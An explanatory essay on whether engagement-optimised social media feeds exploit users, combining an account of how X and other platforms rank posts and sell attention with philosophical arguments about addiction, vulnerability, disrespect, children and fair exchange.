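# Do Engagement-Optimised Recommender Systems Exploit Their Users?

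## How an engagement-optimised feed works and what exploitation means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of an online service sees, by predicting how that user will respond. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), pick the next video on YouTube, and suggest products in online shops. Most of those on social media are designed to increase engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. An engagement-optimised feed ranks posts mainly by how much engagement each is predicted to produce. Users usually pay nothing for these services. The company running the service (the platform) sells their attention to advertisers, in a market usually called the attention economy.

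The philosopher Daniel Susser remarks in *Exploitation in the Platform Age* that it has become common for critics of the technology industry to say that platforms "exploit" their users. Critics mean different things by this. Some hold that feeds take advantage of people's weaknesses, others that users get too little in return for what they give, and others that the fault lies in a market that pushes every platform the same way. Defenders answer that a feed offers people things they like and that anyone may close the app. Much of this dispute depends on two questions that have no obvious answer, namely what a feed actually does and what the word "exploit" commits a critic to.

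### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of academics and industry specialists, divides the building of a feed into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast search that needs little computation then picks candidates from a stock that can contain billions of items. A slower model ranks the candidates, giving each a score meant to capture the value of showing it to this user at this moment. Finally, the platform re-ranks them for secondary purposes, such as keeping one author or one type of video from filling the screen.

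X provides the most detailed current example because it publishes much of its code. X (2026) released a working version of its "For You" feed in May, and in August it added the numerical settings that determine how much each kind of response counts (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). The feed chooses from recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers. To find the strangers' posts, a retrieval model converts the user's activity and every available post into lists of numbers, then selects the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

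Both groups then go to a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. It takes the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, together with a candidate post, and estimates the separate probabilities that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, watch its video, linger over it, mute its author or report it. X says that it has eliminated every hand-written feature from this process. The model infers that a user cares about football, for example, from what the user has done, without an employee specifying it.

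A single formula turns the probabilities into a ranking:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(responseᵢ))

The system multiplies the predicted probability of each possible response to a post by a weight, then adds the results to get the post's score. It shows the highest-scoring posts first. The weights are positive for responses that X wants and negative for those that signal annoyance. According to Social Media Today, the weights in the August release were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a new follow, 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the post's link. They were −31 for a block, −43 for a tap on "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

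*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close study of the August code, shows that these weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. It therefore corrects the widely repeated claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so a report needs a large weight for its tiny probability to affect the total.

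An example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a user on X has two friends who follow the user back. One has posted a holiday photo and the other a complaint about parking. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights for likes and reposts are those of August 2026.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 20 |
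|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Parking complaint | 8% | 1% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.65 |

With a reply weight of 5, the photograph scores (0.5 × 0.30) + (1 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.22 and ranks above the complaint, which scores 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.20. The order flips once the reply weight passes 6, and at 20 the complaint scores well above the photograph. An engineer has changed one number between the two columns, while the posts and the user's tastes have stayed the same. The code that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* examines makes this change, raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. Negative weights lower a post's score. If the model also gave the complaint a one-in-500 chance of provoking a report, that would take 0.468 off its score and drop it back below the photograph.

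After calculating the sum, X cuts the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5 per cent and that of a third to 43.75 per cent. It also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. It then picks 50 posts and, after a last check for spam and other forbidden material, shows about 35.

X changes the weights often. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the release of early December 2026, puts the like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, the latter after a series of increases since August. In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula. According to the reading reproduced in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like then counted half as much as a repost and a reply 27 times as much. In August 2026 a like also counted half as much as a repost, but a reply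 counted only 5 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the models supplying the probabilities have changed as well, but it suggests that there is no natural ratio between the values of different kinds of engagement, so someone at the company has to choose one.

Other platforms have chosen differently. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that Facebook was thought to optimise a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, YouTube the time a user would spend watching, and TikTok a mixture of likes, comments and play time. Moehring and colleagues describe systems that, in addition to engagement, predict how a user would answer a survey question about a post, or score the post for informativeness or toxicity regardless of who is viewing it. A personalised feed can therefore give engagement more or less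 weight, and the charge of exploitation concerns feeds that give it a lot.

### The feedback loop and the sale of attention

According to Narayanan, platforms predict clicks and replies because they cannot measure how showing someone one post affects revenue or loyalty months later. They can measure engagement with every post in the feed, since the user either did something with it or scrolled past. Companies presumably care more about whether people are still using their product next year, but engagement works as a proxy for loyalty and revenue because an engaged user is more likely to come back and see more advertisements.

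The same feedback improves the feed. Recent activity is part of the ranking model's input, so a few likes in the morning can alter what appears in the afternoon without any change to the model. More slowly, the company trains its models on records of how users responded to past posts, and the patterns in those records shape predictions for everyone. People therefore help the service predict use just by using it, whether or not they intend to, because many systems also treat a pause over a post as a response. In X's August code, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score.

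A feed can't learn this way about a post that nobody sees, because the post produces no responses. X handles this through exploration, lifting one little-seen post from a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place and gathering reactions to it. The people who make posts also adjust to how the feed ranks them. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and Narayanan recounts that misleading and sexualised preview images became ubiquitous until the company switched to watch time. People posting on X seem to be adjusting in a similar way, and in November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that a post labelled for fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this penalty was live, because one of the switches controlling it is missing from the public code.

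This makes it hard to say who is responsible for what a feed contains. Narayanan thinks YouTube's rabbit holes emerge from the software and its users together, so he considers it a false choice to ask which of them is leading. A user's clicks are evidence of what that user is inclined to do, but only among the options the platform presented. Users also have some influence over those options. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan pointed out that Twitter's formula gives negative feedback a heavy weight, which lets people improve their feeds by marking what they do not want, though he would have preferred more explicit controls.

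Social media platforms make money from engagement by charging advertisers to place adverts between posts, so the longer people scroll, the more adverts a platform can sell. Suppose a platform inserts one advert for every ten posts and earns $5 per thousand adverts shown (the figures are again invented). A user who scrolls through 300 posts a day sees 30 adverts and brings in 15 cents. If a better ranking stretches the session to 400 posts, that rises to 20 cents. Across 100 million users, the extra five cents comes to $5 million a day, without the platform finding new customers or raising prices. The record of what people respond to also helps the platform choose which adverts to show them, and an advert shown to a receptive person is worth more to the advertiser.

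Platforms can depend on advertising for almost all their income. Susser cites Tim Hwang, a writer on the advertising industry, who reports that advertising supplied 87 per cent of Google's revenue and 98 per cent of Facebook's in 2017. The figures are old, but they show how large the incentive was while these feeds were taking their present form. Moehring and colleagues describe the same incentive inside companies, where managers reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and among investors, who reward firms that can deliver large audiences.

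Still, a platform can earn advertising revenue without making each session as long as possible. A monotonous feed may hold people this week and bore them by next month, which is one reason platforms re-rank for variety. The commercial aim is continued use, and much of the disagreement between critics and defenders is about how far continued use is good for the user.

### What exploitation means

*Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* notes that exploitation, in its most neutral sense, is just the extraction of benefits from some source. A company exploits a seam of coal, and a basketball player exploits a gap in the defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) makes the same point with a chess player who profits from an opponent's weak position. Nobody condemns these players, because their opponents entered a contest that is about looking for weaknesses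 and are free to do the same in return. Every platform with a profitable feed exploits its users in this neutral sense, just as every bakery exploits its customers. The charge against platforms is therefore interesting only if it means that they take advantage of their users wrongfully.

Philosophers have two standard explanations of why taking advantage of someone is wrong. One is that it is unfair, either in its process or in its result. The process is unfair if, for instance, one side deceives the other about the terms. The result can be unfair even when the process is fair. Susser's example is a sweatshop whose owner is honest about the wages and conditions, and whose workers accept them because they have few alternatives. On the usual account, the owner keeps too much of the surplus, the total gain the exchange creates.

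The other explanation of why exploitation is wrong is that using someone's weakness for one's own ends degrades them by failing to treat them with respect. Its best-known defender, Allen Wood, argues in *Exploitation* (1995) that taking advantage of a person's vulnerability is shameful and degrades that person. Some philosophers think that one of these explanations must cover every case. Susser sees no need to choose between them and adopts Matt Zwolinski's definition, on which wrongful exploitation is taking advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way. That seems the sensible starting point for platforms, since critics make both complaints and evidence for one may not support the other.

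An exchange can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and both come out ahead. Price gouging is the standard example. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert is dying of thirst, and a traveller with a spare bottle of water offers to sell it for $1,000. The traveller doesn't lie or make threats, and the hiker understands the offer, accepts it, and lives. Both are better off than if they had never met, especially the hiker, yet most people would say that the traveller exploited the hiker.

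To explain how a hiker can be wronged by a sale that saved their life, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the sale with two alternatives. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a sale on fair terms, and a complaint of unfairness relies on the second comparison. Fair terms are hard to define. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the hiker receives 99.9 per cent of the gain from the sale and the seller only 0.1 per cent, so the wrong cannot simply be that the seller takes the larger share. Cases like this lead some philosophers to argue instead that the seller degrades the hiker by treating a person in mortal danger as an opportunity.

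John Locke drew the line elsewhere. In a short tract on selling, he allowed a merchant to charge more for corn in a town near famine than in a town with plenty, so long as the buyers could afford it, because the higher price was the going rate there. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that generally sells for £100, merely because the captain has to pay. Locke therefore let sellers raise prices in response to general scarcity but not to one buyer's desperation. This distinction has some bearing on recommender systems, which respond to users individually, although they adjust the selection of posts rather than a price.

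A defender of the traveller could reply that the traveller did not strand the hiker in the desert and has only added an option, without which the hiker would die. Susser grants that the gouger neither harms the buyer nor forces the sale, but maintains that the treatment can still be unfair or degrading. Anyone who thinks that consent and mutual benefit make a bargain unobjectionable will find most charges of exploitation against platforms unpersuasive, because hardly anyone is forced to open a social media app and many people enjoy it.

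Anyone who accepts the desert case, on the other hand, has shown only that a free and pleasant service might be exploitative. They still have to say what corresponds to the thirst and to the $1,000 in the life of someone scrolling through a feed, and whether there is another seller nearby. Susser treats whether people are vulnerable, what their alternatives are, and whether the platform is taking advantage of them as partly empirical questions, to be answered case by case.

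Answers to these questions may differ on who or what is to blame. An interactional account places the wrong in what a platform does to each user, just as the wrong in the desert example lies in what the traveller does to the hiker. A structural account places it in the institutions, incentives and distribution of power that shape such dealings, when the resulting rules unfairly favour one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls interactional accounts "transactional", regards most versions of the two as compatible, since an unjust background often puts one party in a position to take advantage of the other.

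## The claim that platforms exploit users' vulnerabilities

Price gouging is a hard case for philosophers because the hiker who pays $1,000 for water still ends up better off. Social media may be an easier case. In *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2020), the business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue that platforms leave many users worse off by addicting them, and that companies wrong those users in three connected ways: by harming them, by demeaning them in getting them to contribute to that harm, and by exploiting them. The exploitation argument relies on the other two, so any weakness in them also weakens it.

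### Wood's theory and the conditions for wrongful exploitation

Bhargava and Velasquez take their idea of exploitation from Allen Wood, for whom exploiting people means using them for one's own ends by playing on some weakness or vulnerability. One of Wood's examples is the drug dealer who profits from an addict's craving. Wood doesn't think exploitation is unjust by definition, and he thinks a society could be fundamentally just even if exploitation pervaded it. A critic of platforms who follows him therefore doesn't have to say what a fair return for a user's attention would be. Under the classification in Snyder's *Exploitation without Fairness* (2024), Bhargava and Velasquez belong with those who think exploitation is wrong because it fails to respect people's humanity.

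Bhargava and Velasquez hold that a company wrongfully exploits a user if it (1) takes advantage of the user's vulnerability (2) to advance its own ends (3) in a way that disrespects the user. They add the third condition because taking advantage of a weakness is often harmless. They concede that philosophers have found problems with Wood's theory of exploitation and that it may not be a complete definition. They claim only that it captures a central part of what exploitation is.

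The second condition is easy to establish, because platforms make their money by showing advertisements to people who keep scrolling. Wood requires only that the exploiter advance some end through the interaction, so even a platform that loses money overall could meet it. Vulnerability and disrespect are harder to establish, and both depend on what platforms do to hold people's attention.

### The design features that hold people

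Bhargava and Velasquez think three common features make platforms addictive. One is the variable reward. Psychologists have found that the best way to keep a behaviour going is to reward it unpredictably, as a slot machine does. Someone who pulls down on the screen to refresh a feed may find a message from an old friend or nothing of interest, and the gesture resembles pulling the machine's lever. Pinterest, an app for collecting images, lets some pictures run off the bottom of the screen, so a curious user has to scroll to see the rest.

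Platforms also reward people with signs of approval. Facebook's "like" button shows users how many others approved of a post, and most other platforms have copied it in some form. Snapchat counts how many days in a row two friends have exchanged photographs, and teenagers can feel intense pressure not to break the run. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, described likes as "a little dopamine hit" and said that their inventors were "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology".

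Lastly, platforms remove stopping cues. Readers used to reach the bottom of a web page and have to decide whether to load another. With infinite scroll, more posts load automatically, so readers no longer face that decision. According to Bhargava and Velasquez, engineers developed some of these techniques to keep gamblers at electronic casino machines, and designers later used them in computer games and websites.

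None of the three features requires a recommender system. A feed that listed friends' posts in chronological order could scroll endlessly, have like buttons and be more rewarding on some days than on others. A critic who blames the ranking therefore has to show what it adds to these features.

### The argument from harm

Bhargava and Velasquez define addiction by the six components listed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The activity dominates a person's thoughts and alters their mood, and they need more of it to get the same effect. Being without it causes distress, doing it causes conflict, and the person relapses after trying to stop. Long hours on a platform are evidence of addiction but don't by themselves constitute it.

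Most of the harm Bhargava and Velasquez describe comes from lost time. Addicted users have less time for sleep, work and friends, and they keep interrupting what remains to check the feed. To explain why this is a serious moral matter and not just a bad habit, Bhargava and Velasquez draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that she thinks a life with dignity requires and everyone has a right to. They argue that addiction to social media damages seven of them: life, bodily health, thought, emotion, practical reason, affiliation and play. They think the worst damage to practical reason is that addicts lose some control over how much of their lives social media takes up. Much of the research they cite is correlational, and they rely on a smaller number of longitudinal and experimental studies to claim that addiction causes the harm.

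Bhargava and Velasquez argue that the benefits of social media don't justify its addictive features, because a platform can connect old friends and spread news without variable rewards or infinite scroll. A defender might answer that surgery harms people too, and that billions of people get enough from social media to outweigh what some of them lose. They reply that the comparison fails because surgeons cannot operate without cutting.

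This reply is most convincing about infinite scroll, which a company could replace with a "load more" button with little effect on anyone's friendships. It is less convincing about likes, since part of the pleasure of sharing a photograph is learning that friends enjoyed it. Personalised ranking is even harder to separate from the benefits. The predictions that keep someone scrolling past midnight also find posts they are glad to have seen, so a company that weakened them would reduce the late-night scrolling but also show users fewer of those posts.

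### The argument from insult

According to Bhargava and Velasquez, ranking adds an addictive feedback loop, in which the feed adapts to its user and so using the platform makes it more addictive for that person.

A feed changes along with its user, unlike a cigarette. A smoker's craving may grow with every packet, and in that sense all addictions deepen with use, but the cigarette stays the same and is the same for everybody who buys the brand. Television companies also used audience ratings to decide what to broadcast, but they could only adjust a schedule for millions of viewers at once, whereas a recommender system adjusts to each viewer continuously.

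Bhargava and Velasquez think that a company insults its users, as well as harming them, when it gets them to supply the means of their own addiction. They compare this with paternalism. Officials who ban something for people's own good condescend to them by implying that they don't know what is good for them, but the officials have at least considered their good. A company that uses people's own behaviour to addict them implies something worse, that their interests don't matter at all. The insult is distinct from the harm, because a tobacco company can injure its customers without enlisting them to make cigarettes more addictive.

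Still, learning from people's behaviour seems to insult them only if the result is bad for them, even if the harm doesn't depend on the insult. A barber who remembers how a customer likes their hair also uses the customer's past behaviour to bring them back, and nobody finds that demeaning. Bhargava and Velasquez are also rather quick to infer that a feed is more addictive because it holds someone longer. If a system works out that a user likes carpentry and stops showing them celebrity gossip, they may stay longer because the feed has got better. Engagement data alone can't distinguish that user from one who can't stop.

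Part of the insult may come from secrecy. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a café whose coffee, unknown to its customers, becomes more addictive each time they buy a cup. They think the café would behave less badly if it told people, and that platforms could likewise reduce the insult by disclosing how they use behavioural data. However, disclosure would not make the coffee less addictive, so the harm would remain.

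### Two sources of vulnerability

Bhargava and Velasquez find two ways in which users meet the remaining condition, vulnerability. The first is that addiction makes users crave the platform. The platform profits whenever that craving brings them back, much as a dealer profits from an addict.

The second arises because people need the internet for ordinary life. Objects or situations that recovered addicts associate with their addiction can set off cravings years later. A former gambler can stay away from casinos, and a former heroin user can leave the neighbourhood where people used it. But someone who has given up social media still needs a phone or laptop to read work email, get university assignments and see medical test results, and each of these tasks can revive the craving. Bhargava and Velasquez regard exploitation by social media as especially invidious because its targets are made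 vulnerable by society's reliance on the internet rather than by unusual desires.

Binge eating is perhaps a better comparison than heroin. People who binge on food must go on eating, so they have the same difficulty as former social media users, and the problem is not unique to the internet. People can also need the internet without needing social media. Bhargava and Velasquez partly answer this point by noting that many student groups organise on social media, some employers expect staff to post there, and local governments use it for emergency alerts. But the argument about cues requires only that people can't avoid screens and that screens are enough to bring the craving back. If using a banking app doesn't make many former users want to scroll, this source of vulnerability is much smaller than Bhargava and Velasquez suppose.

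### Smartphones as parasites

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks make a similar complaint without relying on addiction. Their paper in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), responds to a debate about where the mind ends. Some philosophers hold that a notebook someone relies on to remember things can count as part of that person's mind, and a smartphone looks like an even better candidate. Brown and Brooks disagree because companies design phones, unlike maps or Scrabble racks, to manipulate users' attention and behaviour for the companies' benefit. They conclude that phones are external to the mind and live in symbiosis with it, sometimes as parasites.

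Biologists call a species a parasite if it benefits from a close relationship with another species that it harms. Head lice, for example, feed on their host's blood and cause itching. Gut bacteria also live off their hosts, but they help with digestion and immunity, so biologists call that relationship a mutualism. In Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*, a summary of the paper for general readers, Brown and Brooks say that people and phones began as mutualists. They say the relationship shifted towards parasitism as phones became nearly indispensable and popular apps came to serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users. In ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), a university press release, Brown limited the claim to "some of the apps" and said that users resemble hosts "at least some of the time".

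The comparison also suggests how the bad relationship persists. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, but sometimes cheat by nipping the larger fish themselves. The larger fish may then chase the wrasse away or stop visiting. Brown and Brooks conclude from cases like this that a host can stop a partner from exploiting it only if it can detect the exploitation and respond. Phone users have difficulty doing either. Technology companies don't publicise which features keep people picking up the phone, and users who notice can't simply stop using it, because banks and governments have moved their services onto it. This dependence on the phone is close to Bhargava and Velasquez's second source of vulnerability, but it applies to anyone with a bank account, whether or not they have ever been addicted.

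The two arguments differ more over what makes the relationship bad. Bhargava and Velasquez's argument requires a vulnerability and an act of disrespect, while Brown and Brooks's requires neither, since a louse can't disrespect anyone. The comparison with parasites therefore identifies, by itself, a conflict of interests and not a moral wrong. Their test is also stricter in one respect, because a parasite leaves its host worse off. The traveller selling water in the desert is therefore not a parasite, however much he charges. Brown seems to relax this requirement in a later interview, ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, where she suggests that phone users ask whether "someone else" is "benefitting more". That is a question about fairness, and one side could benefit more even if both were better off.

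Some readers doubt the paper's reasoning about the mind. One argued, in an online discussion of the abstract, that people's own minds regularly lead them to act against their goals, so the fact that something thwarts a person can't show that it lies outside their mind. That may well be right, though no company profits from a person's bad temper. The objection bears on whether a phone is part of the mind, but doesn't answer the complaint about the companies.

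### Users who are not addicted

As it stands, Bhargava and Velasquez's argument covers people who are addicted to social media, people who have recovered, and people whom a platform is getting addicted. It does not cover the many users outside these groups who scroll for twenty minutes longer than they intended and feel slightly annoyed.

There are reasons to think such people are vulnerable too. In their *Précis of Extended Mind-Wandering* on the Brains Blog, the philosophers Bruineberg and Fabry discuss people who suddenly find themselves scrolling, perhaps while trying to listen to a talk, and suggest that platforms seem built for this kind of habitual use. In *Vulnerable by Design* (2024), Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues object to laws that identify vulnerable people mainly by characteristics such as age or disability. They argue that the design of a recommender system can make anyone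 vulnerable. For example, dieting videos may do most viewers no harm, but a system that keeps showing them to someone with an eating disorder may hurt that person badly. The legal categories that Nyhan and colleagues reviewed don't explicitly cover eating disorders.

If every susceptibility counts as a vulnerability, however, the idea is too broad to be useful. A baker who lets the smell of bread drift into the street would be playing on a vulnerability, the hunger of people walking past. A sensible limit is to count only weaknesses that get people to do what they otherwise would not. Absent-minded scrolling may qualify, at least for someone who would have stopped if the page had ended, and the platform gains from it. But this case lacks the disrespect that Bhargava and Velasquez establish by appealing to addiction and its harms, because losing twenty minutes is not an assault on anyone's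 dignity.

A critic could reply that exploitation doesn't require harm, as the desert case suggests, and that Wood finds something degrading in having one's weakness used at all. The claim of exploitation would then cover ordinary users too. But the critic would have to explain what is wrong with a transaction that leaves neither side worse off, which is the hard case Bhargava and Velasquez set out to avoid.

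### Creating a weakness and using one

Wood's definition does not depend on where a weakness comes from. The traveller in the desert found the hiker already thirsty, and could say in his defence that he had only given the hiker another option. If he had emptied the hiker's bottle the night before, he would not have that defence, and most people would think his conduct far worse, because he would have caused the danger as well as profited from it.

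The platforms Bhargava and Velasquez describe resemble this second traveller, because the company's design produces the craving and the company then earns money from it. But in Wood's sense, only using a weakness is exploitation, not creating one. A company that addicted people by accident and earned nothing from them would have harmed them without exploiting them. A new app that attracted people already addicted to an older one would be exploiting a weakness it didn't create.

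To addict someone, a platform's design has to act on something already present in that person. Bhargava and Velasquez mention low self-control and neuroticism as traits that make some people easier to addict. They also accept that depression and anxiety lead some people into addictive use, while addictive use makes others depressed and anxious. A platform may therefore have caused some users' vulnerabilities, while other users were vulnerable before they joined. This difference probably affects how much blame the company deserves, but it matters less to whether the company exploited them. If a platform keeps a lonely person scrolling, it is hard to see why their earlier loneliness would make that acceptable.

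### Companies that give users' interests some weight

The condition of disrespect looks weakest when checked against how actual feeds work. Bhargava and Velasquez write that users' interests "do not figure into" a social media company's decisions. Taken literally, that is false of many companies. X's formula lowers the score of posts that a user is likely to mute or report, and some platforms rank posts partly by how users would answer a survey about them. If the disrespect lies in telling people that they don't matter at all, a company could avoid it by giving their interests a little weight.

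One answer is that such companies don't care about users for the users' own sake. Farmers look after the health of cattle they intend to sell, and a platform has a similar reason to avoid annoying people so much that they leave. But an outsider can rarely tell this motive from a better one, and Bhargava and Velasquez say they make no claim about what companies intend. Bhargava and Velasquez could instead claim that a company must give users' interests enough weight, not just some. This is more plausible, but it requires an account of how much is enough, which they don't provide.

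Wood's own view suggests a better reply. He thinks taking advantage of someone is itself degrading, so an exploiter can't remove the degradation by showing concern in other ways. A dealer who hands out clean needles cares to some extent whether his customers live, but still exploits them. Similarly, a company might filter out upsetting posts and offer a reminder to take a break while continuing to profit from users who can't stop. Whether it disrespects them would then depend on what it does about the weakness it profits from. The charge of disrespect would be hard to sustain if the company learned that a feature was producing compulsive use and gave up revenue to remove it, but would still stand if the company kept the feature and added a reminder.

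### Children

The argument is stronger in nearly every respect when the users are children. Bhargava and Velasquez observe that children encounter the internet when they lack full moral agency and are most susceptible to addiction. Children are therefore vulnerable before any platform affects them, and the argument no longer depends on how many adults meet a clinical definition of addiction. The defence that users choose freely is also weaker, because most societies don't consider a ten-year-old's consent enough to make a deal acceptable.

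Legal protection is weaker too. A shop may not sell cigarettes to a child and a casino must turn a child away, but the internet is lawful for everyone, and a child who stays off it is at a disadvantage at school and among friends. Bhargava and Velasquez wrote in 2020 that platforms' minimum ages had been almost entirely ineffective because a child could enter a different age. Australia's government has since banned under-age users from social media, a step that Brown and Brooks support. Exposure also differs by income. Bhargava and Velasquez cite a 2019 survey in which American teenagers in low-income communities spent nearly two hours a day more on screens than those in wealthier ones.

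The features that keep adults using a platform may also appeal to needs that are stronger in childhood. The campaign group Fairplay (2021) accused companies of keeping children on an "endless treadmill" with manipulative designs that prey on their fear of missing out, need for esteem and sensitivity to social pressure. Snapchat's streaks, which count the consecutive days two friends have exchanged snaps, combine most of these pressures, because a child who stops lets down a friend.

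Disrespect is also easier to show when the users are children. Adults generally owe children more than they owe each other, including some protection from their own impulses, so a company that gives a child's interests only a little weight falls further short than one that treats an adult the same way. This argument does not extend the charge to adults, or to a platform that really does keep children out. But the objections about consent and about ordinary, unaddicted use are much weaker when a service knows it has young users and ranks their feeds for engagement.

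## The claim that users get an unfair deal for their attention and data

One charge of exploitation is that users get too little in return for giving platforms their attention and a detailed record of their behaviour. A critic can make this charge without claiming that anyone is addicted, or even worse off, just as a worker who is glad to have a job may still think the wage unfair. Both complaints face the difficulty of saying what a fair return would be.

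### What makes a deal unfair

An exchange can be unfair in its process, which philosophers call procedural unfairness, or in its result, which they call substantive unfairness. Some dealings between platforms and users have plainly been procedurally unfair. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) accept that many companies have used subterfuge to collect data that people never meant to share, and that those people have a clear complaint. But a critic who objects to the exchange as a whole has to show that it would be unfair even if every platform were honest about it.

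The simplest standard for a fair outcome in an exchange is that both sides gain equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the sale of an old television. The seller would take anything above $50 and the buyer would pay up to $100, so a price of $75 leaves each of them $25 better off. At $95 the seller would gain $45 and the buyer only $5, which looks like a worse deal for the buyer. But equal gain fails as a general test of exploitation, because in the desert case the hiker gets nearly all the surplus.

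Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher, argued that a fair price is what a good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. Applying this test doesn't require measuring anyone's gain. Water would cost a dollar or two in such a market, no matter how thirsty the buyer was, so the traveller overcharges the hiker even though the hiker gains more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the test as procedural because it concerns the conditions under which a price is set, not how the gains are divided.

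Unequal knowledge and pressure do not always make a price unfair, though. Professors earn a living from knowing more than their students, and someone who has left their lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich without the shop wronging them. But a rescuer who demands $100,000 from a drowning swimmer is asking an unfair price. The strength of the pressure seems to matter, and so does its source, since a hungry customer has more of a grievance if somebody stole their lunch. Other philosophers make the source central. Susser mentions Hillel Steiner, who traces unfair divisions to past injustice, and John Roemer, who traces them to background inequality.

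Wertheimer's test is awkward to apply to a feed because platforms and their rivals usually charge users no money. Users instead see adverts and give up data, so applying the test means estimating how much of each they would accept if they understood the deal and could easily switch platforms. Nobody can observe that market, because a person's friends tend to be on one particular service and few people know what a platform earns from them. The test therefore gives a clear definition of taking too much from users, but no figure to compare with what platforms actually take.

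### One user and one platform

Some invented figures make the claim easier to examine. Suppose a user would pay up to $280 a year for a service rather than go without it, and would pay $40 a year to be rid of its adverts and data collection. The platform earns $70 a year by showing this user adverts and spends $10 on providing the service. Then:

user's gain = 280 − 40 = $240

platform's gain = 70 − 10 = $60

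The user gets 80 per cent of the $300 surplus, so if exploitation meant taking the larger share, the user would be exploiting the platform.

This result depends heavily on the $280, which is the user's own estimate of what the service is worth and could be wrong. Susser discusses the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill's work on personalised prices, which shows how sellers can profit when buyers misjudge how much they will use or enjoy a product. Gym memberships bought on 1 January are a familiar example. In every row of the table below, the user believes the service is worth $280 and uses it the same amount, so the platform's gain stays the same.

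| What the service is really worth to the user | User's gain | Platform's gain | Total surplus | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $280 | $240 | $60 | $300 | 80% |
| $100 | $60 | $60 | $120 | 50% |
| $70 | $30 | $60 | $90 | 33% |
| $20 | −$20 | $60 | $40 | None (a loss) |

If the service's true value to the user is below $100, the platform gets the larger share, and if it is below $40, the user would be better off without the service. Economists have tried to measure what social media is worth to people, but the amount users would pay for it, or accept to give it up, does not by itself show whether they are mistaken about its value.

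It is also unclear who could correct them. Benn and Lazar doubt that a liberal critic should rely on judgements about what makes other people's lives go better. The critic can avoid some of this difficulty by using the user's own considered opinion. If someone decides, looking back, that a year of scrolling was worth about $20, no outsider has imposed a standard on them. But these later judgements can also be wrong, perhaps because people remember their guilt about wasted evenings more easily than the jokes they enjoyed.

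Even in the top row, the user might have a complaint under Wertheimer's test. Suppose that in a competitive market the platform would have to return $20 of its revenue to the user, in cash or as a better service. The user would then gain $260 and the platform $40. By keeping the $20, the platform overcharges a user who already has four-fifths of the surplus, just as the traveller overcharges the hiker. The user's large share therefore doesn't prove that the deal is fair, although it makes the overcharge look less serious.

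### Where the advertising money comes from

The example leaves out the advertiser, who supplies the $70. Susser thinks advertising based on personal data takes unfair advantage of people's dependence on digital services. In the United States, companies can collect data with few legal limits, and users generally have to accept the terms or do without the service, which is hardly possible for someone whose employer uses Google Docs. But Susser also sets out two conflicting answers to the question of who gains from the arrangement.

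Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", thinks the money ultimately comes from users. Platforms collect what she calls "behavioural surplus", information about people's desires, habits and hang-ups, and advertisers use it to steer users into buying things. If adverts lead the user in the example to spend $150 on things that turn out to be worth only $90 to them, their gain falls by $60, from $240 to $180.

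Tim Hwang thinks that the predictions platforms sell are largely wrong and that the adverts seldom get anyone to buy anything. If he is right, the advertiser in the example has spent $70 for nothing, the user keeps the full $240, and the combined gain of user, platform and advertiser is $230. Susser observes that the system would then be exploiting advertisers, for the benefit of users as well as platforms.

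Which account is right depends on how well advertising works, and the answer may differ from one advert to the next. Neither account covers the case in which an advert works and the buyer is pleased with the purchase. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, relied on this possibility when he wrote that people who have to see adverts want them to be relevant. For Zuboff's account to hold, adverts must therefore be effective and also get people to buy things they would have been better off without.

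Hwang's account may also be too optimistic about how users fare. Companies have to recover what they spend on advertising, and if they do it by raising prices, people pay for their free feeds through the goods they buy. Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, quotes the Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy making a similar argument about broadcasting. They thought it beyond dispute that consumers paid far more for it through advertising than it would have cost to provide directly.

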